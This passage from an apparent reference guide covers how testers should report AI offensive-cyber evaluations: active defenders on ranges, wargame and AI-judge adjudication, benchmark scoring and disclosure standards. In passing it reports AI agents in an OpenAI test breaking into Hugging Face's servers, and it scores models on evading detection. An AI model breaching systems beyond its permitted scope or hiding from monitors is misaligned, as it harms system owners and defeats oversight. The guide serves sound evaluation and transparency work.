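Until recently, cyber ranges mostly didn't respond when a model attacked them. In its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders and didn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. An attack that would have alerted security staff could score as well as a stealthy one. This matters because models may not improve as much at stealth as at other skills. On Irregular's smaller tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but 52 percent on evading detection. Its predecessor had scored 51 percent on evasion, so a range without detection would have left out the skill in which the new model had barely improved.

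Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two simulated networks for an hour, first undefended and then with AI defenders that could change settings, block connections and shut down suspicious programs. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender protecting a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
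| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine had little effect because the attacker bypassed it. On the small network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker used the same flaw on the other server. A reader who knew only that the range had "an active defender" could not predict whether the attacker would capture most of the flags or none.

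The paper's abstract gives the attacker's success rate against defenders as 0 to 55 percent. That range leaves out the defenders that protected a single machine, against which the attacker still captured 60 to 70 percent of the flags. The introduction is more exact because it links the drop to zero with "the most effective defensive strategy".

The way the defenders won also limits what the result shows. On the larger network, they blocked incoming connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. A business that did this would lock out its customers along with the attacker. The researchers measured captured flags and compromised machines, but not whether legitimate users could still work. A defended range needs a rule that services must stay available, or a defender can win by making them unreachable.

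The researchers also ran two larger exercises from a commercial supplier. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an AI did. In a company network, a defender running Opus 4.6 reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 percent and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. A smaller model defending the same network noticed the attacker ten times sooner but lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. It had failed to replace stolen passwords and had locked itself out. Because a defender can notice an attack early and still fail to stop it, a report should describe what the defenders could see, what they could do and what they did.

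In both exercises the defender had maps of the network, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start, while the attacker had to discover everything. The researchers consider this realistic because defenders know their own systems. Real security staff have years to prepare, but they seldom know an attack will begin in half an hour, and they have other work to do.

These results date from April 2026. The attacker was a model that Mythos Preview had already surpassed on AISI's range, and the defenders were AI systems. The results are good evidence that active defence can greatly change a score, but they don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would fare against a human security team. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy had neither human nor AI responders.

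### Access items and the misreadings they prevent

The table lists the access conditions that a report on an offensive-capability exercise should include. Testers should also say when a condition was accidental, as AISI did with its router, or unknown.

| Item | What to state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier, date received, and whether customers get the same version | An early checkpoint's score describes the released model. |
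| Harness and tools | Software, tools and any helper agents | The model achieved the result by itself. |
| Internet access | What the model could reach and what it retrieved | The model worked out an answer that it had looked up. |
| Safeguards | Which layers were on, and how many runs ended in refusal | Any customer could do this, or a model that refused was unable to. |
| Code and hints | Whole program or single function, with the exact prompts | A model that recognised a flaw in one function could have found it in the whole program. |
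| Starting position | Location in the network, passwords, and any unplanned access | The model broke in from outside. |
| Mitigations and updates | Which protections were off, who turned them off, and the date of the last update | The attack would work on an ordinary, up-to-date computer. |
| Monitoring and response | Who or what was watching, and what they could do | The model can beat a defended company. |
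| Penalty for being noticed | Whether an alarm ended the run or made it harder | The model can work undetected. |
| Defenders' preparation | Knowledge, head start, and whether services had to stay available | The same defence would suit a business that has to stay open. |

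## Disclose who judged success and how

A report can fully describe both sides' equipment but omit who decided that the attack worked. The best-known dispute over such a ruling concerns a Japanese naval wargame in 1942.

### The carriers at Midway

In early May 1942, a month before the Battle of Midway, Japanese officers aboard the battleship *Yamato* played through their plan to capture the island. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, ran the game and was its chief umpire. In the game, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the number to three, which left *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* was still ruled sunk but was back for a later game about the South Pacific, according to the Naval War College Museum's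 *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021).

In the real battle, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers. The U.S. Naval Institute likened the game to Millennium Challenge 2002 and drew the usual conclusion that the umpires had not wanted to offend their superiors.

Rob Doane, the museum's curator, thinks Ugaki had a good reason. During the battle, B-17 bombers from Midway found the carriers, dropped dozens of bombs on them from high altitude and hit nothing. Only dive-bombers and torpedoes could reliably hit a ship turning at speed. Nine hits by high-altitude bombers was therefore very unlikely, and even three was generous. But if Ugaki thought the game's rules overrated such bombers, he should have corrected the rules for every later attack instead of changing one result.

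Peter Perla, a writer on wargame design, also defends Ugaki in a passage from *The Art of Wargaming* quoted by Galarneau (1991) in *Japanese Midway Wargame*. The game had raised the question of what the carriers would do if an American fleet appeared on their flank while their aircraft were away bombing Midway. Ugaki said that this danger needed more thought. Perla argues that the failure was "ignoring the questions and issues raised by the play", not changing a few dice rolls.

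*Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016) describes how the officers responded to the warning. When Yamamoto asked how the carriers would respond to such an ambush, their air officer answered with a motto that loosely means "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto then told the carrier commander to keep half his level bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes, but the commander did not follow the order in the battle.

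Hanson also describes a ruling that is much harder to defend. The officer playing the Americans had brought carriers in on the Japanese flank, earlier than anyone expected, and badly damaged the Japanese carriers. An umpire declared the move "impossible" and removed the threat, although the player pleaded in tears. The real American fleet attacked at almost the same time and place. The move contradicted the planners' assumption that the American fleet would stay in Hawaii until the attack on Midway began. By treating that assumption as a rule, the umpire prevented the game from testing it.

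The same navy had responded better to an unfavorable result eight months earlier. In a September 1941 game about attacking Pearl Harbor, the defenders' patrols spotted the Japanese force, which lost two carriers and did little damage. The planners accepted the result and changed the route so that the carriers would approach from the north and cover the last stretch at high speed in the dark.

No records of the Midway game survive, and the story of the dice comes from a book first published in 1951 by Mitsuo Fuchida, a pilot who attended the game. Historians have shown that some of Fuchida's other war stories were false, including his claim that he attended Japan's surrender. Hanson identifies Fuchida's co-author, Masatake Okumiya, as the umpire who ruled that there were nine hits, so two witnesses wrote the book, but neither was neutral. Hanson thinks umpires may change a result if they thoroughly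 document the change and their reason for it. If Ugaki had done so, there would be much less dispute about what happened in the game.

### Rules, judgement and the dominant player

The Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* describes three methods of adjudication. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules determine the result of every move, as in chess. In free adjudication, the umpire relies on professional judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication combines the two, usually by letting a senior umpire change the result the rules produce. Ugaki's ruling on the bombers was semi-rigid.

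Rigid adjudication reduces the umpire's bias, but the rules can be wrong without anyone noticing. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) reprints an essay in which Robert Rubel of the Naval War College recalls a student game that a computer program adjudicated. Players who commanded US aircraft kept complaining about their results. The organisers investigated and found that the program gave tactical aircraft only 25 percent effectiveness on every night mission, a figure that dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles.

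Free adjudication is quicker and can handle moves the rules do not cover. It typically fails through the "hand wave", in which an umpire allows something without checking whether it is possible. Rubel gives the example of a Marine brigade joining up with its stored equipment at sea, which nobody had shown could be done. The remedy is for umpires to record the major assumptions behind their rulings, so that analysts can later reject any conclusion that depends on a bad one.

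Adjudication can also be closed, where the umpires decide without the players, or open, where both sides discuss the move and the players determine the result. Players may know something the umpires missed, but they also want to win. The same trade-off arises when an AI company can dispute the scoring of its model before a tester publishes, so testers should report whether the company had that opportunity.

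Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that adjudicators are the "dominant players" in a game rather than impartial controllers. They decide what each attempted move achieves, and so what everyone else has to respond to. Downes-Martin thinks this makes the usual methods unreliable for novel problems, on which there is little experience or data. The remedy is to study the adjudicators' behaviour as closely as the players'.

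This argument is weaker when success is easy to check, as when a model must retrieve a hidden string. But someone still chose where to hide the string and decided that retrieving it would count as success, and those choices can matter more than any later judgement of the result.

### The same dice under four methods

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much the method matters when an AI system adjudicates. Daniel Epstein works at Monash University and founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that runs wargames. He reused nine games from a Long Game Project exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's servers. In each game, seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, followed fixed scripts for six turns, giving 42 actions per game and 378 in all.

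For each action, the player states the chance of success and gives arguments for and against. The adjudicator turns these into a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus the modifier, is at least as high as the difficulty. The exercise's published rules were:

- difficulty = (100 − stated percentage) ÷ 5 + 1, rounded and kept between 1 and 20
- modifier = number of arguments for − number against, kept between −3 and +3, plus any adjustment for the player's resources

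In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60 percent chance of success. The rules give a difficulty of 9 and, in this case, a modifier of 2. A roll of 10 makes the total 12, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging the same action freely, set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, so the same roll failed. The action would succeed on a roll of 7 or more under the rules, a 70 percent chance, but would need 12 or more under Gemini's ruling, a 45 percent chance. The outcomes differ on rolls of 7 to 11, a quarter of the time.

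Epstein kept the original die rolls and scripts and had other adjudicators rule on the same actions. Any change in an outcome therefore came from the adjudicator, including its random variation between runs. The table lists the four methods and the equivalents Epstein suggests for grading AI systems' work.

| Method | Who sets the difficulty | Equivalent in AI grading |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | A fixed scoring rule |
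| Semi-rigid | The rulebook, with adjustments that an AI judge has to explain | A rubric that the judge may adjust |
| Free | An AI judge | A grade based on overall judgement |
| Panel | Four AI judges from different developers, whose median estimate decides | A jury |

Epstein also had two AI judges rule on the same actions again to measure the noise floor, which is the share of rulings a judge changes on a repeat judgment. This measurement counted only the rulings that changed an outcome.

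| AI judge | Noise floor, semi-rigid | Noise floor, free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Opus changed about 60 of the 378 outcomes between runs as a free judge, compared with about 11 as a semi-rigid judge. Epstein had expected judges to vary less when they started from the rulebook's number. Copying that number can't fully explain the difference, because Opus was more consistent than Gemini even though it kept the rulebook's difficulty in only 16 percent of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with 93 percent for Gemini.

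The noise floor also affects comparisons between judges. Replacing Opus with Gemini as the free judge changed 17.5 percent of outcomes, but most of that change was random variation. Two judges with these noise floors and no real difference between them would still disagree on about 14.7 percent of outcomes, the average of the two noise floors. That leaves only about 3 percentage points for the difference between the models, and nine games are too few to confirm even that. Someone who ran each judge only once would have attributed the full 17.5 percent to the choice of model.

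### Why the pass rate hid the changes

The panel changed the rulebook's outcome for 40 of the 378 actions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, and an auditor who compared only those totals would miss most of the disagreement. Epstein did not run the panel twice, so nobody knows how many of the 40 changes were noise.

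A model's overall score in a cyber test could also stay stable while the list of tasks it passed changed. This would matter to a company that wanted to know which of its systems were at risk.

Disagreement among the four judges about an action's chances was little help in identifying doubtful rulings, though Epstein had hoped it would be. The panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's in 10.5 percent of the cases with wide disagreement and 9.1 percent of those with narrow disagreement. The judges could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. So testers who want to know how stable an AI judge is should probably run it twice rather than ask how confident it is.

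Agreement among AI judges doesn't make them right either. In an example Epstein gives from a separate benchmark on Australian clinical policy, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to a question, and an AI auditor checking the answer key agreed with them even though the original policy document contradicted that answer.

### Fifteen rulings and 190

The exercise had four published findings, each about how often something happened in the nine games. Epstein worked out how many rulings each finding depended on and whether it held under other adjudicators.

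| Finding | Rulings it rests on | Games, as published | Games, six AI adjudicators | Games, four repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The players adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
| Outside investigators gain access to evidence the laboratory had kept private | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 | 6 to 7 |
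| Investigators name a weakness in their evidence that sceptics share | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 |

The finding about the next generation of agents was the least stable. Four of the six AI adjudicators changed it, and so did the second run of every judge that Epstein repeated. The finding depended on whether one action succeeded, and judges ruled on that action fewer than twice per game on average. If a free judge changes about 15 percent of outcomes on a second run, it will change about two of the 15 rulings on that action, and either change could reverse the result of a game.

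If asked to rule again, the same judge would change nearly 30 of the 190 rulings behind the release condition. But the players adopt the condition when a running total passes a threshold, and changes from success to failure mostly cancel out changes from failure to success. The finding held in all nine games on every judge's first run, and in eight of nine on one repeat.

The number of rulings is only a partial guide to stability. The finding with only 11 rulings never moved by more than one game, perhaps because most judges thought the action behind it was likely to succeed. Epstein presents the rule about counting rulings as a hypothesis based on four findings, but it is still a useful check because testers can count rulings from their existing logs. A claim that a model completed a whole attack may rest on a single ruling about the final step, even if the test produced hundreds of others.

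None of this shows which rulings were right, because the exercise had no correct answers and human experts have not yet judged the same actions. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of them. A judge that starts from the rulebook may repeat the rulebook's mistakes more consistently, like the program that underrated night missions. The data come from nine games of one scenario. The repeat runs came six weeks after the first, so some of the measured noise may come from changes the companies made to their models. Epstein was also reanalysing an exercise by the Long Game Project, which could gain business if more people adopted these methods.

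Epstein has not tested whether the results carry over to judges that grade AI systems' work with a rubric. The general pattern probably carries over, since any judge has more room to vary when it has no fixed starting point. The percentages may differ a lot, especially if the judge has to answer a factual question about a computer log.

### An adjudication statement

Epstein proposes that anyone who publishes results from an AI judge include a short statement with eight items. The last column of the table shows what Epstein could report for the experiment.

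| Item | What to state | Epstein's own entry |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How the judge rules, how far it may depart from the rubric, and how abstentions count | Four methods; only the panel could abstain |
| Judge | Exact model, provider, settings and harness, and how the testers handled refusals and errors | Models named, but exact versions and some settings not recorded |
| Rubric | Full text, and the order in which the judge saw the items | One prompt per method, available on request |
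| Agreement | How often judges agree, or how many rulings change with another developer's model | Reported for both AI judges and the panel |
| Judge's share | How much of the score, or of its variation, comes from the judge | Reported |
| Human audit | How many rulings people checked, who they were, and how often they disagreed | None yet |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | A count for every headline conclusion | 190, 76, 15 and 11 |
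| Noise floor | The share of rulings that change when the same judge grades the same items again | 2.9 to 6.1% semi-rigid; 13.5 to 15.9% free |

The gaps in the last column show that testers can easily fail to record details, even in a study of record-keeping. Most of the statement takes little effort to write if testers save the details as they work. Measuring the noise floor requires running the judge once more on stored results, which usually takes much less effort than repeating an attack on a cyber range.

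Testers can also give the judge less to decide. Epstein suggests using a fixed program to score everything a computer can check, leaving the rest to the judge, and publishing how much of the score each controls. If the score is a sum of points and the judge controls 15 percent of them, a different judge can change the total by at most 15 percentage points. Even so, a small change could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores or push one over a pass mark.

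### Strings, steps and stolen money

Cyber tests have an advantage over wargames because a computer can often check directly whether an attack worked. But an automatic check covers only what its designers thought to look for.

The simplest check is a hidden string. ExploitGym uses one to test whether a model can turn a known flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's own code. According to Epoch AI, the model has to read the string, which should be possible only if the attack works. Retrieving the string is good evidence that the model reached it, but does not show how. The model may have used a flaw other than the one being tested, found the string in the scoring software, or followed a published solution, as the teams of agents did on a commercial practice network. Testers can create a new string for every run, which prevents a model from copying an old answer but not from looking up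 the method.

A string also gives no credit for an attack that nearly worked. ExploitBench instead awards up to 16 points for the abilities a model gains on the way to running its own code. For the cyber range Cooling Tower, Epoch AI's index uses the average number of steps completed. AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts but did not give its average. Epoch AI therefore had to leave the result out, although no other model had finished the range. Testers can avoid this by publishing both the completion rate and the average number of steps.

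The unit of success can also change what a score means. SCONE-Bench tests attacks on 405 blockchain contracts that hackers have exploited. Anthropic's main measure is the amount of simulated money stolen, while Epoch AI uses the percentage of contracts exploited. A model that exploited one contract holding a large sum could outscore a model that exploited a hundred contracts holding little money on Anthropic's measure, but score far lower on Epoch AI's.

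### Crashes and patches

CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws that software developers have repaired. The model receives a description of one flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the program. The test runs that input on both the old and repaired versions, and the attempt succeeds only if the old version crashes and the repaired one doesn't, because an input that crashes both probably triggered some other flaw.

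This method checks an attack without a human or AI judge, but it can reject real discoveries. Epoch AI found that about 5 percent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95 percent as the highest achievable score and adjusts a raw score of 76 percent to 80 percent (76 ÷ 95). Epoch AI suspects that this correction is too small, because the instructions don't make it very clear that the model must use the described flaw. Anthropic reported that leading models can crash the programs more than 95 percent of the time when any flaw counts. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be successful attacks on a flaw other than the one described, and a small difference between two high scores is weak evidence of which model is better at finding crashes.

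The check also depends on the quality of the repair. If developers fixed a flaw only partly, a correct input may crash both versions and count as a failure. If the repair also removed a second flaw, an attack on that second flaw would count as a success. Testers can find such cases by having someone examine a sample of the successes and failures.

Even a correctly scored crash shows only that an attacker may be able to stop a service. Taking control of the machine usually requires much more work. A report should therefore say "crashed", not "hacked", when the test measured crashes.

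### An AI judge in ExploitGym

ExploitGym has the opposite problem from CyberGym, because retrieving a secret string doesn't show which flaw the model used. It therefore counts an attempt as successful only if the model retrieves the string and an AI judge decides that the attack used the assigned flaw.

The judge may reject a valid attack because the model explained it badly, or accept an invalid one because the model explained it convincingly. Its task is more factual than judging a regulator's chances in a wargame, so its noise floor is probably lower than those Epstein measured for free judges, but testers would have to run the judge twice to check. They should also publish the number of retrieved strings alongside the number the judge accepted. If a model retrieved 300 strings and the judge accepted 200, readers would know that the judge had rejected a third of the apparent successes.

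Evaluators also have to judge which tasks are possible at all. ExploitGym's designers estimated for Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of its 898 flaws allow an attacker to run code when the target's protections are at the benchmark's usual settings. A model that succeeds on 449 flaws would score 50 percent if the total includes every flaw. If the total includes only the exploitable ones, it would score about 71 percent if their true share is 70 percent, or 83 percent if it is 60 percent. A report should therefore give the number of successes and explain the choice of total.

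### False positives and severity

When a model reports a new flaw in real software, no answer key exists, so a person usually has to decide whether the flaw is real, whether it affects security and how serious it is.

A false positive is a report of a problem that isn't there, but people disagree about what counts as a problem. Of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported in curl, the curl team rejected four outright and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The false positive rate is therefore 9 percent (4 ÷ 45) if any real bug counts as a success, but 89 percent (40 ÷ 45) if only vulnerabilities count. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer who wants to fix all kinds of bugs, and the higher one to someone assessing a claim about the model's hacking ability.

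This may also explain an apparent contradiction in Epoch AI's account of the earlier Mythos scan of curl. Epoch AI counts four false positives but also reports that curl's maintainers remarked on how few there were. Both statements could be true if the maintainers were thinking of all the bugs in the scan's report, not just the claimed vulnerabilities.

"False-positive rate" can also mean the share of sound code that a scanner wrongly flags. Because most functions are sound, a scanner's false alarms can far outnumber the real flaws it finds, as with the small models that Fort tested. A scanner that flags nine real flaws and 100 of 10,000 sound functions has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, but about 92 percent of its flags are wrong (100 ÷ 109). A company could truthfully advertise the 1 percent without disclosing that most flags are false alarms, which people then have to check. A red-team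 report should therefore give the underlying counts.

A working exploit is the most convincing evidence that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview produced fewer false positives than earlier models partly because it was so good at writing exploits, which let it check its findings. But the lack of an exploit does not prove that a report is false, since the model may have run out of time or the flaw may be dangerous only in combination with another.

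A vulnerability's severity is harder to check than its existence, because it depends on how people use the software and what an attacker could gain. Yet many headline numbers rely on severity ratings. The 262 percent rise that Epoch AI found in May covered only vulnerabilities rated high or critical. If organisations had started rating similar flaws more severely that spring, the count would have risen even without any new discoveries. Reports that count "serious" flaws should therefore disclose who rated them, on what scale, and whether the raters worked for the company whose model found them.

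Security experts could rate flaws using a method from wargaming. Epstein describes how the game designer Tom Mouat has participants estimate an action's chances independently and reveal their estimates at the same moment, so that nobody can copy a senior colleague. The organisers use the median and record how widely the estimates varied. Security experts could do the same, without knowing which model or person found each flaw. If three of five experts rated a flaw critical and two rated it low, the median would be critical. The report should also give the split, because one changed vote would have removed the flaw from the headline count.

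## Use existing reporting standards and decide what to withhold

Several organisations have published lists of what a report on an AI test should contain, and some laws require developers to publish some of this information. Testers can use these lists instead of inventing a format, but they have to adapt them, because the main ones suit question-and-answer tests better than attacks on networks. They also have to decide what to withhold, because a full account of a successful attack can help someone repeat it.

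### What STREAM requires

STREAM is a standard for reporting how AI models perform on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions and tasks) relevant to chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues introduced it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Most of the eight authors worked at organisations that test AI models or study how to govern them, including the evaluator METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research centre GovAI.

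The first version of STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. The last column of the table, which is not part of STREAM, suggests what a report on a cyberattack exercise would have to add.

| Category | Criteria | What the report must explain | Additions for a cyberattack exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat in question, the scores that would show danger or its absence, and an example question | Claims the exercise cannot support |
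| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions, origin of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers | Rule changes, excluded runs and the noise floor |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits | Starting position, internet access and hints |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | Successes on each task, and runs that broke the rules |
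| Baseline performance | 5 | How people or other systems did, and with what time and tools | What the defenders could see and do |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, evidence that would have changed them, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements | Who could edit or block the report |

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point for meeting its fuller standard. For example, a report earns half a point for giving a confidence interval and a full point if it also gives the number of runs. Information the developer published elsewhere does not count, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one document. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report good enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets all the criteria.

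The list of gaps is more useful than the total score. A report that fully met 14 criteria and missed the other 14 would score the same as one that half met all 28, but the first might not identify the model tested.

STREAM grades the quality of the report rather than the quality of the test, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it describes the test clearly enough for readers to find the flaws.

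The standard leaves out red-teaming and studies of human uplift. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to apply to both, but warn that meeting them would not be enough, because these methods raise further questions. The result of an uplift study depends on who the participants are and how long they have. A study lasting a few days may not show what a novice could learn from a model over several months. Participants may also work with a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen, which may be easier or harder to make than the pathogen itself. Red-teaming results also depend on who takes part, because testers choose each move in response to the last one and a different team might find different weaknesses.

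McCaslin and colleagues thought STREAM would be relatively straightforward to extend to cybersecurity. That seems right for capture-the-flag tasks, which are similar to benchmarks, but a cyber range with active defenders would need many more criteria.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports that accompanied OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in its tally, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were not met by any.

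All three reports included a version of the same virology test, but gave different details about it.

| Report | Criteria met at least partly | Included for the virology test | Left out for the virology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Human experts' scores | Confidence intervals |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human experts' scores | Confidence intervals |
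| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Confidence intervals | Human experts' scores |

Some omissions changed what readers could learn. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Their comparison was imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test than the model.

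In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on the virology test, which OpenAI ran in a format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, later had the models pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. This is more a reason to report results under more than one condition than a failure of disclosure, because OpenAI did state which format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards.

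None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of how the testers tried to elicit the model's best performance, or a concrete account of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The details of elicitation would matter most in an offensive-capability exercise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders using better harnesses have reportedly found greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release testing had measured.

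All three analysts had helped write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing that companies needed it. To limit bias, they had two people assess most of the tests independently and invited the companies to object. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the results show what they disclosed unprompted but don't show whether they would follow a standard. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, and had the impression that reporting was improving.

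### Newer guidance and the gap it leaves

Several newer formats cover similar information. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for each evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that can present the same information differently to developers, auditors and policymakers. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

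These formats contain little that is specific to AI attackers. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-teaming of safeguards and tests of AI agents. Agent tests would include most exercises on a cyber range. Many of the document's practices also apply to agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for guidance on harnesses and isolated test environments.

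The Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute takes a broader approach. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out five minimum disclosures for any evaluation:

- the intent of the measurement and the uses it applies to
- the method
- the exact model or system, with its settings
- the limits of the result, including statistical uncertainty
- any potential conflicts of interest

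The first four overlap heavily with STREAM. The fifth is a useful addition because none of STREAM's 28 criteria covers who paid for the test. ISED also recommends stating whether a test represents one attempt by an ordinary user or hundreds of attempts by someone trying to misuse the model, which is the choice of k in pass@k. For an offensive-capability exercise, testers could take the detailed questions from STREAM, the item on conflicts of interest from the Canadian guidance, and the items on rules, access and defenders from earlier in this reference.

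### What the law requires in December 2026

The law requires much less detail. Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, a large developer releasing a new frontier model (one of the most capable) must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. According to the act's findings, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), not all developers' voluntary reporting was "consistent and sufficient". But a developer can still publish a summary without stating how many attempts a model made or what help it had.

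The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their riskiest models. They have to publish only a summary, and only if it helps people assess or reduce the risk. METR (2025) offers developers a free template, with headings for the qualifications and resources of evaluation teams and for independent outside assessors.

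New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers, but is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, explains that all three also cover models that a company uses internally. This matters for offensive capability because Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that developers send the most sensitive indicators, such as those about insider threats, to regulators in confidence.

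Duties to report incidents leave a gap too. SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents therefore did not trigger a mandatory report, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but has kept it secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. The administration later declined to release key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). If the government announces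 that a model has passed a review under this framework, outsiders will not know what passing required.

### Separate the attack from its conditions

Testers often have good reason to withhold part of a result. For each detail, they can ask whether it would help an attacker do something new, and whether a reader who lacked it would misinterpret the headline claim. Most of the test conditions that readers need, such as a budget of 50 million tokens or the absence of opponents, are of little use to attackers.

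| Subject | Usually safe to publish | Usually better to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The kind of attack and what it achieved | Exploit code and complete logs |
| Target | The type of system, its protections and the date of its last update | The name and location of an unrepaired flaw |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and how long testers spent trying to get round them | The prompts that worked |
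| Tasks | Their number and source, with one censored example | Answers, and tasks that testers plan to use again |
| Harness | Tools, helper agents and limits | Code that would greatly improve an attacker's results |
| Adjudication | Method, noise floor and number of rulings | Parts of the scoring instructions that reveal the solution |

Testers may withhold material to protect the test as well as to prevent harm. ISED recommends withholding much of a test's content because developers might otherwise train future models on it, deliberately or not, and make the test useless. Testers should say which reason applies, because a secret answer key and a secret exploit need different precautions.

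SecureBio's outside test of GPT-5.5 shows how short the public part of a report can be. SecureBio assessed two checkpoints between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter disabled throughout. It stated these conditions in three sentences, none of which would help anyone make a weapon.

Testers can also show where they have removed something. STREAM includes an invented example in which a model answers a question about modifying a pathogen. The pathogen's name and four laboratory steps are blacked out, and a note says the steps ran to about 600 words. Readers cannot follow the instructions, but they can see that the model had to write a long procedure and not just recall a fact. SB 53 similarly lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely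 can, and keep the original for five years.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence than exploit code is. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings between AI companies and evaluators, who said that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. But the conditions of an offensive-capability exercise mostly concern the test rather than the model's training. A company has a reasonable case for keeping the code of a good harness private, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of failed attempts.

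Testers should also stop withholding information when the reason for withholding it no longer applies. They can publish the details of a flaw once enough users have installed the fix, and set a date to review anything else they withhold. Without such a date, harmless material can stay secret for decades, as Van Riper's memo did.

Secrecy can hurt the organisation that imposes it. In a 2023 review of Pentagon wargaming, the US Government Accountability Office found that obstacles to sharing information made the games less useful to the department itself. It also found that the Pentagon had no standard education or qualifications for the people who ran the games.

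### A restricted annex and an outside reviewer

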